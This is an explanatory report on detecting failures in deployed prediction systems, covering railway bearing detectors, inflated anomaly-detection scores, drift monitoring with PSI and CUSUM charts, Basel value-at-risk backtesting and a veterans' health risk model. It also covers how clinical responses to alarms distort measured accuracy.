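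The bearing was in much worse condition than the 103°F reading indicated. Fortune (2024) reported from the NTSB's hearing that surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed through Salem. The detector's infrared sensor measures the temperature of part of the bearing's outer surface for a fraction of a second. Heat from the rollers inside takes time to reach that surface, so a bearing that is failing fast can be far cooler outside than inside. The NTSB concluded that this limitation, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors together left the crew without enough warning. The crew began to stop the train when the critical alarm came, but it derailed just beyond the detector.

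A trend rule might have stopped the train at Salem. Between Sebring and Salem the reading rose by 65°F in 11 miles, or about 6°F per mile. At that rate, it would have passed 170°F about 11 miles after Salem, 8 miles before the next detector, and reached about 218°F at East Palestine, where the actual reading was even higher. So the two low readings were enough to justify a warning, even though the second was too low to show the full danger.

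However, this calculation relies on hindsight, and it is easy to find a rule that would have caught one known failure. Before adopting this one, a railway would need to know what share of healthy bearings also warm by 65°F between two detectors. If 1 in 10,000 do, the rule would have the same problem with false alarms as the detector in the earlier example. A trend alert would be less disruptive if the crew slowed the train while an analyst checked the readings, and stopped it only if the analyst found no harmless explanation.

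### What had changed by 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration study bearing detection systems, then set rules for how far apart detectors may be and how railways must respond to their alerts. It also asked the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, to build a database of bearing failures and replacements. Alarm thresholds are hard to set because few failures are recorded, and such a database would help to fill that gap.

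According to Fortune, the six largest railways had agreed to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature. Neither promise would have changed the outcome at East Palestine. Norfolk Southern already had the 170°F rule, and the three detectors were already 15 miles apart on average, because the short gap before Salem offset the long one after it. A limit on the longest gap might have helped more. If the temperature rose steadily after Salem, an extra detector halfway to East Palestine would have measured about 178°F, just enough to stop the train.

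Federal regulations did not require hot bearing detectors when the train derailed. Within weeks, FRA advised railways to review their thresholds and look at trends across several detectors, but the advice was not binding. WVXU's *Rep. Emilia Sykes introduces new railway safety bill* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Department of Transportation disbanded the Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, the regulator's main forum for developing new safety standards with railways and unions, and that FRA announced the committee's return in January 2026. Unions objected that the new committee has only half as many members.

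Congress came closest to acting in May 2026, when a House committee added the Railway Safety Act to a large transport funding bill and approved the package 54 to 11. The act's sponsor, quoted in The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*, said it would make the largest railways use better detection technology and install more sensors near populated areas. The Association of American Railroads opposed the act. Its president argues in FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* that 2025 was the industry's safest year on several measures, including derailments and equipment-caused accidents, and that fixed mandates would add costs without a proven benefit.

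The safety record is weak evidence about alarm thresholds, because failures like the one at East Palestine are so rare that the industry could have several good years with a poor threshold. A stronger argument against fixed mandates is that a law setting the alarm temperature might make it harder for railways to replace a single-reading rule with a better one based on trends. A law that required railways to report missed failures and false alarms would avoid this problem.

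The bill got no further. In July, Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that the chair of the Senate's public works committee was leaning against attaching the rail measure to an extension of the existing highway law. Land Line reported in *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* that the House package never reached a full vote. Land Line expects Congress to pass another extension and leave a long-term bill to the next Congress in 2027.

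### How one lucky hit can earn a high score

Papers on new anomaly detectors often report high accuracy, but many of these results depend on point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any single moment of an anomaly, the rule counts every moment of that anomaly as detected.

Suppose a pump's sensor records one reading a minute for 10,000 minutes, and the pump is faulty for 500 of them in a row. A "detector" that ignores the data flags 1% of the minutes at random. On average it flags 5 minutes during the fault and 95 outside it. Researchers usually combine two measures into a single score, F1. One is precision, the share of flagged minutes that are truly faulty (the positive predictive value, counted by minute). The other is recall, the share of faulty minutes that the detector flags (its sensitivity). F1 is their harmonic mean:

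F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty minutes counted as detected | 5 | 500 |
| False alarms | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 5% | 84% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The random detector gets this credit if it hits the fault at least once, which is over 99% likely. Real detectors also score higher. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector's recall rises from 0.20 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, although its output has not changed.

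*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives a sensible reason for the rule. A detector doesn't need to flag every minute of an anomaly, because a person who receives one alert can examine that stretch of data and find the rest. The same reasoning supports counting sepsis alerts by patient. But point adjustment counts hits and false alarms in different units. In the example, it counts one detected fault as 500 hits and each false alarm as one. Someone who checked the pump after every alarm would make 95 wasted trips to find one fault.

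Several stricter versions exist:

- One gives credit only if the detector flags the anomaly within its first few time steps. With a limit of ten minutes, the random detector's chance of getting credit falls to about 10%.
- Another, known as PA%K, requires the detector to flag at least K% of the anomaly. At 20%, the random detector would have to flag 100 of the 500 minutes, which is practically impossible.
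- A third gives credit only from the first hit onwards, so earlier detection earns a higher score. It suits faults that do damage for as long as they last, but the random detector would still have an F1 of about 0.8.

A railway should probably prefer the first version and set the limit by how long a train needs to stop. Ordinary point adjustment gives full credit to an alarm raised in the last minute before a derailment.

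### What remains without point adjustment

Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random guessing can score higher than leading models under point adjustment, and *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes the same problem. Kim and colleagues also found that without the adjustment, an untrained neural network did about as well as existing methods. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced a larger and cleaner benchmark of 1,070 series and found that simple statistical methods often beat neural networks. A buyer should therefore compare any new detector with a simple one, as a forecaster compares a model with the seasonal naive forecast.

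Researchers have since proposed many replacement scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors can also score well on these, using six benchmarks that include an archive of 250 series. It measured how often a single run of a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score. This happened on at most 11% of series for affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms close in time to a real anomaly. The figure was at most 5% for scores related to AUROC, and at most 2% for PA%K and for scores that summarize precision and recall across all thresholds.

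The random detector did much better under some scores when Lyu ran it several times and kept only the best result, as a researcher trying many settings might. Under affiliation-F1, it reached the 90% mark on a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98% after 41. Under the AUROC family of scores, it passed a quarter after about 9 to 11 attempts. Scores based on precision and recall hardly changed, except on one benchmark with many attempts. A random detector's AUROC is already 0.5 on average, so a little luck can bring it close to that of a mediocre real detector. Its average precision is close to the share of anomalous points, often a few per cent, so it needs much more luck to catch up. Lyu recommends scores based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report a single run or disclose how many they tried.

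Another remedy is to subtract what a random detector would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows this correction from the study of clustering:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

In the pump example, random guessing scores a point-adjusted F1 of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. A model that scores 0.95 therefore has an adjusted score of 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44. The same correction is useful for newer scores that give partial credit for alarms just before or after an anomaly, because lengthening the period that earns credit can raise a detector's score simply by including more random alarms.

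Even a fair benchmark score may not apply to a railway, because faults are much more common in test data than in service. In the pump example, 5% of the minutes are faulty. If 5% of train passes involved a failing bearing, 99.8% of the detector's alarms would be right, instead of 9%. A railway can estimate its own false-alarm rate by running the detector silently on ordinary traffic and counting the false alarms, which takes far less time than waiting for failures. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the first million passes would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

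## How can operators tell that a deployed model has become worse?

A model that passed its tests can lose accuracy later because of drift, a change in the data or in how they relate to the outcome. Operators can detect this most reliably by comparing forecasts with outcomes as they arrive, against an error limit set in advance. Checks on the model's inputs give an earlier warning but are a poor measure of how much accuracy has been lost. Any error limit will sometimes flag a good model or miss a bad one, so operators should investigate an alarm before replacing the model.

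### Three kinds of change

- **The inputs change.** The city has a summer with far more hot evenings than the demand model's training data contained. The model has little experience of such evenings and may forecast them badly, even if people use their air conditioning exactly as before.
- **The outcome becomes more or less common.** A hospital has half as many sepsis cases as last year, so a larger share of the sepsis model's alarms are false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.
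- **The relation between inputs and outcome changes.** Homes replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, so a freezing evening brings much higher demand than it used to. The temperatures look normal, but the forecasts are too low.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is the hardest to detect. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, no summary of a model's own scores can reveal such a change better than chance. The model calculates all its outputs from the inputs, including any estimate of its uncertainty, so the distribution of outputs stays the same too. In a test on 10,000 photographs, pooled uncertainty scores detected blurring and other corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

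Sanderink's main example is a model that ranks up to 100 US shares related to AI by their expected returns. In 2021 the average correlation between its rankings and the shares' actual rankings over the next 90 days was about −0.07, slightly worse than guessing. Market volatility, which many trading firms use to decide when to reduce risk, did not indicate that the model was failing.

### When outcomes arrive late

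To detect a changed relation, an operator needs outcomes. The city's meters supply them within the hour, and a bank knows its trading loss by the next day. A model that predicts hospital admission within 90 days takes much longer to check. If it fails on 1 January, the first complete outcomes arrive at the start of April. Staff who act on a correct warning may also prevent the event, which makes the warning look wrong.

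Operators can detect a decline sooner by using partial outcomes instead of waiting for complete ones. For example, a hospital can count admissions in the first 30 days and compare them with the usual number at that stage. In Sanderink's simulations, a monitor that used early returns raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that averaged completed outcomes. The result comes from one group of shares, so the gain could be quite different elsewhere.

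Operators can see the number of alarms immediately. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and staff temporarily switched the model off. A jump in alarms doesn't show whether they are wrong, but it is a good reason to check.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

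The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, measures how far an input has moved from its distribution in the training data. The operator divides the input's range into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the training data in band i, and aᵢ is the share of recent data. If the shares are identical, the PSI is 0. Any difference makes it positive, because the two factors always have the same sign. The table shows the calculation for temperatures on summer evenings.

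| Temperature | Training data | This summer | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20°C | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 20–25°C | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 25–30°C | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Above 30°C | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.1 counts as a significant change. This summer's PSI exceeds that threshold, mainly because of the hottest evenings. The operator has to compare summers with summers, or the PSI will exceed 0.1 every autumn.

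The 0.1 threshold is not adjusted for sample size. With n recent observations and B bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, if the training set is large and the observations are independent. For 60 evenings, that is 0.05 with four bands and 0.15 with ten, so with ten bands the PSI would usually exceed the threshold even if nothing had changed. With 50,000 records, a PSI of 0.002 is far more than chance would produce, but the change is probably too small to matter.

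### Input tests and the loss of coverage

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) examined whether tests on a model's inputs show how badly it will fail. Eight models predicted details of business orders, such as the payment terms or the shipping point. Each model gave a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, as a prediction interval does for numbers. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, used orders from February to July to set the size of the answer sets, and tested the models on later orders.

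| What the model predicted | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Weight of the most important input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
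| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. When Lee repeated the exercise using only orders from 2018 and 2019, no model lost more than 2 points, so the large losses were not just a result of time passing.

Lee used three tests to compare old and new input records: the PSI, a statistical distance, and a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. All three detected a change on all eight tasks, but the correlation between their readings and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. An operator relying on them would have received the same warning about the useless payment terms model as about the sales office model, which was fine.

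The result is weaker evidence against the PSI than it appears. Lee counted any PSI above 0.002 as a detection, instead of the usual 0.1. The classifier could tell old records from new ones over 99.9% of the time on every task, so its readings barely varied and could hardly have tracked the damage. With only eight tasks, the true correlation could also be much higher than 0.19.

The weight of the most important input was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83, and 0.85 across 16 tasks that included Lee's eight and others from different fields. For two of the worst models, the most important input was the order's document number, and new orders almost always have numbers the model has never seen. The sales office model also relied heavily on one input, but that input's values stayed largely the same. An operator can calculate this weight before using a model, though the weight was a much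 poorer guide for neural networks and random forests than for the boosted decision trees in Lee's main test.

The three worst models also became more confident as their coverage collapsed, so monitoring their confidence would have been actively misleading.

### Adding up the errors

Once outcomes are available, the operator can monitor the errors directly. A single large error may be bad luck, while a run of moderate errors in the same direction probably isn't. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such runs by keeping a running total:

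new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. The allowance makes the total drift back to zero while the model works properly. Operators commonly set the allowance to half the typical error and the limit to four times the typical error.

The city's demand forecasts have a typical error of 21 MW, so the allowance is 10.5 MW and the limit is 84 MW. Suppose a new data centre opens on the third day and adds about 21 MW to demand every evening.

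| Evening | Demand minus forecast | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 MW | 0 + 6 − 10.5 is below zero | 0 |
| 2 | −14 MW | 0 − 14 − 10.5 is below zero | 0 |
| 3 | 31 MW | 0 + 31 − 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 18 MW | 20.5 + 18 − 10.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 MW | 28 + 2 − 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 40 MW | 19.5 + 40 − 10.5 | 49 |
| 7 | 27 MW | 49 + 27 − 10.5 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 12 MW | 65.5 + 12 − 10.5 | 67 |
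| 9 | 34 MW | 67 + 34 − 10.5 | 90.5 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds on the ninth evening, the seventh with the data centre running. No error reached twice the typical size, and demand passed the model's 95% quantile only once, so neither a limit on single errors nor a count of misses would have shown much by then. The chart also helps investigators date the change. The total was last at zero on the second evening, so the change probably began on the third.

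If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this chart takes about 8 evenings on average to detect a shift of 21 MW and gives a false alarm about once in 340 evenings. Raising the limit to five times the typical error reduces false alarms to about one in 930 evenings and delays detection by two evenings. Real demand errors tend to come in runs, for example during a heat wave, which causes extra false alarms. The operator should therefore test the limit on past errors. The operator also needs a second chart, with the signs reversed, to detect forecasts that are too high.

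### The Basel traffic light

The CUSUM chart doesn't specify how operators should respond, but international banking rules set a fixed penalty for each result. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators, lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. These models forecast value at risk (VaR), the 99% quantile of a day's trading loss. A day when the loss exceeds this forecast is called an exception.

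Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count a bank's exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. The count determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Basel multiplier | US multiplier in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Amber, often called yellow | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 |

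In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. If the bank cannot calculate its VaR or profit for a day, that day counts as an exception, so missing data cannot reduce the bank's exception count.

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day, so it should have 2.5 in 250 days. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

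C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the same calculation for models that understate the risk.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
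|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. No single cut-off separates good models from bad ones, so the Committee chose three zones. In the amber zone, supervisors should ask for more information about the model before they act. The penalties in this zone roughly match the likely error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if losses follow a bell curve, a bank would have to raise its VaR by about 13% to get back to 99%. For five exceptions, the multiplier also rises by about 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70.

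The exception count reacts slowly. If a model's coverage suddenly fell to 95%, exceptions would come about once every 20 trading days, and a bank that already had two would take about three months to leave the green zone. The count also ignores when exceptions happen. If a model's coverage is right every day, past exceptions don't help predict future ones. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) shows that exceptions in the previous ten business days predicted further ones, more strongly during the pandemic. This suggests that the models adapted too slowly. A bank could detect this by checking whether exceptions cluster as well as counting them.

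### What happened in market shocks

In the first quarter of 2020, nine of the largest US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions (days when losses exceeded the value-at-risk, or VaR, forecast), about ten times as many as correct models would produce. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the models or the markets caused the excess. It applies several simple VaR models to a portfolio split equally among shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which widens its forecast after large price moves, had 6 exceptions. The same model type had 9 if its settings dated from 2019, and 11 if its market data were also a week old.

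Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, concluded that the main cause was the extraordinary market rather than bad models. The comparison supports them, though they note that banks tend to set their VaR cautiously, which may have kept the banks' exceptions down. Whatever the cause, the forecasts badly understated the risk. The comparison helps more with choosing a response, because it suggests that switching to another standard model would not have helped much, while fresher data might have.

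Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total for market risk. Regulators feared that banks would lend less in response during the crisis. They first capped the multipliers at their end-2019 level, then excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March 2020. British regulators also offered temporary relief, which the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) describes.

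The next big test of banks' VAR models came in April 2025, when US President Trump announced new tariffs. US banks had 34 exceptions that quarter, the most since the 207 of early 2020, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. This time penalties took effect, and JP Morgan's capital multiplier rose to 3.5, the US figure for six exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Barclays had five exceptions in the same quarter and lost its green status for the first time since 2018, according to Risk.net's *Barclays logs five VAR breaches amid tariff turmoil*.

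Goldman Sachs had three exceptions in early 2026, and its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to Risk.net's *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. Three exceptions would not normally be enough to raise the multiplier, but exceptions stay in the count for about a year, and *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* records two in spring 2025 and one late that year.

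### A health model whose alarms got worse

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate which of the more than 5 million veterans in its primary care will go to hospital or die within 90 days. The model was trained on data from 2016 and was in use from January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the hospital admissions and deaths that followed. The table describes the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, whom the agency treats as high-risk.

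| | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went to hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Share of them whom the model flagged (sensitivity) | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right (positive predictive value) | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |

The model barely changed before the pandemic, but by the end of the period it was producing an estimated 18,288 more false positives than at the start. Its AUROC stayed stable, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have missed the increase.

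Kolla and colleagues also found shifts in 19 inputs, such as telehealth use and hospital stays, and named them as possible causes. But when they retrained the model without the shifted and most influential inputs, its performance declined just as much. The drop in hospital stays and deaths, the outcomes the model predicts, can explain nearly all of the decline. The model always flags the 10% of veterans with the highest predicted risk, even when fewer veterans are in danger. With sensitivity unchanged at 48.4%, a fall in the outcome rate from 3.76% to 2.97% would by itself have reduced the positive predictive value to 14.4%. Some veterans who needed a hospital bed may also have stayed away during the pandemic, in which case the model was right about the health of some patients counted as false positives.

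The drift also affected a quality measure that relies on the model, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. This share looked steady, at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who received such care, the share who neither went to hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

### Choosing a response

Amusa and colleagues found that few papers on clinical models in use describe any ongoing monitoring, so there is little evidence on who should respond to drift and how. The Basel rules are unusually clear about these responsibilities, and some of their principles would suit other fields. The table shows one way an organization could divide the responsibilities.

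| Response | When it fits | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | After every alarm | Anyone who uses or monitors the model |
| Recalibrate | The errors are steady, and the model still ranks cases well | The team that runs the model, within limits agreed in advance |
| Retrain | The relation has changed for good, and there is enough new data | The model's owner, after an independent test of the new version |
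| Restrict | The model fails only in certain conditions | The manager responsible for the decisions, or a regulator |
| Switch to the fallback | The fallback is now more accurate, or a mistake could do serious harm | Staff on duty, at once and without asking permission |

Operators should check the data first, because a broken sensor or a delayed feed can look like drift. Banks must document and explain every exception. It also helps to run a simple model alongside the main one, as Abboud and colleagues did after the event. If only the main model gets worse, the fault is probably in that model, but if both do, the conditions they forecast have probably changed.

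Recalibration is often enough. In the data centre example, the steady 21 MW shortfall raises the model's typical error from 21 to about 30 MW, and adding 21 MW to every forecast removes the increase. If the fallback's typical error is also 30 MW, switching to it would not help. Recalibration would not help the veterans' model, because rescaling the probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged and the same 10% would still be flagged. The agency would have to flag fewer people when fewer are at risk.

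Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Retraining needs data from after the change, which may be scarce or describe a crisis that is already ending. When Lee retrained the three worst models every quarter, two gained 15 to 19 points of coverage and the third gained 2, but all three remained unreliable. Adaptive conformal inference recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage, but on the sales group task its answer sets grew to include at least 74% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful.

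Restricting a model keeps it in use where it still works. The Basel rules restrict models one trading desk at a time. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula but can keep using the model for other desks. The city's operator could likewise use the fallback only on evenings above 30°C.

Switching off a model too readily has drawbacks. In Sanderink's simulation, a rule stopped trading whenever the model's recent rankings had been poor. It stayed out of the market 47% of the time, and return per unit of risk fell from 2.7 to 1.9, while the worst loss in a crisis shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%. Staff on duty should still be able to switch a model off, because an unnecessary switch to a decent fallback usually does little harm, while a delay during a real failure can do a lot. Turning the model back on is rarely urgent,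 so it can wait for approval from someone who neither built the model nor depends on it.

Someone also needs the authority to suspend the rule, as regulators did in March 2020. A US bank must apply the penalty multiplier unless its regulator tells it otherwise in writing, according to guidance from the OCC, which supervises national banks. A hospital or grid operator could adopt the same safeguard by requiring every exemption to have a written reason, an end date and a signature from someone outside the team whose model failed.

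## Why can a good forecast look wrong once people act on it?

If a hospital alarm leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the records look the same as for a false alarm. The model's measured accuracy can therefore fall when its alarms help patients. A hospital can correct the figures if it knows how much the treatment helps, or avoid the distortion by withholding some alarms at random. Retraining the model on the distorted records is more dangerous, because the new version may stop flagging the patients who most need treatment.

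### When a prevented event counts as a false alarm

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and raises an alarm for 100 of them. Under usual care, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the 900 patients without an alarm. Staff respond to the alarms, and treatment keeps 20 of the 40 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody responds | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, patient deteriorates | 40 | 20 |
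| Alarm, patient stays well | 60 | 80 |
| No alarm, patient deteriorates | 10 | 10 |
| No alarm, patient stays well | 890 | 890 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |

Each patient's score from the model is the same in both columns. If treatment had saved all 40, the positive predictive value and sensitivity would both be zero, and a manager who saw only those figures might switch the model off.

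Medical researchers call such responses confounding medical interventions. They distort any check that compares forecasts with outcomes, including a CUSUM chart of the errors. A silent run, in which nobody acts on the forecasts, avoids the problem, but only until the hospital starts using the model.

### Correcting the figures

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction:

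true positive predictive value = observed value − (model's effect on the outcome rate / alarm rate)

In the example, the model reduces deteriorations from 50 to 30 per 1,000 patients, so its effect is −0.02. The alarm rate is 0.10 and the observed value is 0.20:

0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40

Sensitivity needs the same correction. Without the model, 3% + 2% = 5% of patients would deteriorate. The patients it misses make up 1% of all patients, so its sensitivity is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Among patients without an alarm, the share who stay well needs no correction, as long as the model does not change their care.

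The −0.02 is hard to estimate because the hospital observes only the 30 deteriorations that still happen. It could compare the current rate with the rate before the model's launch, but that works only if nothing else has changed. For example, hospital stays among US veterans fell during the pandemic, and a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop to the model.

Ansari and colleagues instead calculate the effect from the treatment:

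model's effect = (treatment effect × share treated) after launch − (treatment effect × share treated) before launch

Suppose doctors treated 2% of patients before the model's launch and 10% afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points. The model's effect on average risk is then (−0.25 × 0.10) − (−0.25 × 0.02) = −0.02, a drop of 2 percentage points. If the hospital wrongly believes that treatment lowers risk by 30 points, it will estimate the positive predictive value at 44% instead of 40%.

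### How far to trust the correction

To show the size of the problem, Ansari and colleagues took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered its test records to simulate doctors responding to its alarms. The AUROC fell to 0.24 as the share of flagged patients treated and the treatment's success rate both approached 100%. This is far worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because the patients with the highest scores had become the least likely to deteriorate.

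They then tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which something else, such as a new laboratory test, also led doctors to treat more patients.

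However, the simulated doctors never acted on signs that were missing from the model's data. Real doctors do, which makes treatment effects hard to estimate. If they give a drug mainly to patients who look sicker than their records suggest, a simple comparison makes the drug look less effective than it is. No test on the hospital's own records can rule this out, so the simulations leave the correction's weakest point largely untested.

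The correction also assumes that the model changes care only through its alarms. Suppose doctors relax when no alarm sounds, and 15 of the 900 patients without an alarm deteriorate instead of 10. Even with the right figure for the model's overall effect, the formulas would give a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% and a positive predictive value of 35% instead of 40%. Two of the simulated scenarios included some such reassurance without distorting the estimates, but a hospital can't assume that its doctors' reactions will be equally harmless.

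Finally, the method covers only yes/no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes would need a more elaborate version.

### Withholding alarms and other alternatives

| Method | What the hospital learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the figures | Estimates of the model's true accuracy | Needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect |
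| Withhold some alarms at random | The model's accuracy, measured directly | Some patients miss treatment that would have helped |
| Track patient outcomes only | Whether patients are doing better overall | Cannot separate the model from the treatment, the staff or the season |
| Run a CUSUM chart on untreated patients | Whether the model's accuracy has changed | Does not measure accuracy, and can be slow if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk |

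The most reliable way to measure the positive predictive value is to withhold alarms at random. In the example, measuring it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 withheld alarms. Treatment would have prevented a fifth of those patients, about 18, from deteriorating. Patients whose doctors saw an alarm but didn't treat them can't be used instead, because the doctors may have had good reasons to think that those patients were in less danger.

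Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alarms becomes harder to justify once they are part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022) that giving every patient a score can be unethical, because nobody can then update the model properly and its scores eventually become inaccurate for everyone. They propose withholding scores from a random group and training the next version on that group. The group must be large enough to make the new version accurate, but not so large that too many patients go without scores.

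They prove that with a well-chosen group size, the total harm from missing and inaccurate scores grows roughly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times as much harm, compared with eight times as much if the scores stay inaccurate. The proof assumes that patients' risks keep changing and that more accurate scores lead to better care. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The case for withholding scores seems weaker when an alarm gives staff only an hour to save a life, because the harm to each patient in the group is much greater.

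Tracking outcomes alone takes little effort and shows whether patients' health improves, which matters most to them. But if outcomes don't improve, the model may still be accurate, because doctors may be ignoring it or the treatment may not work.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor an algorithm using only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. They compare patients with similar predicted risks, so it does not matter that most untreated patients have low scores. The method is valid if doctors choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information, or if any bias in their choices stays constant. For example, if doctors always pick out the sicker patients for treatment, those left untreated might deteriorate 25% of the time when the true risk is 30%. A later rise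 to 35% among untreated patients would still reveal a change of 10 points.

If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, few high-risk patients remain to monitor. In simulations, this shortage substantially delayed the alarm when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six CUSUM procedures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. A seventh, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomly choosing who received a follow-up appointment helped only if the change affected patients with appointments. It slowed detection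 if the change affected patients without appointments, because it left fewer of them to observe. The best procedure overall looked for groups of patients whose predictions were too extreme, and it worked about as well without randomization.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

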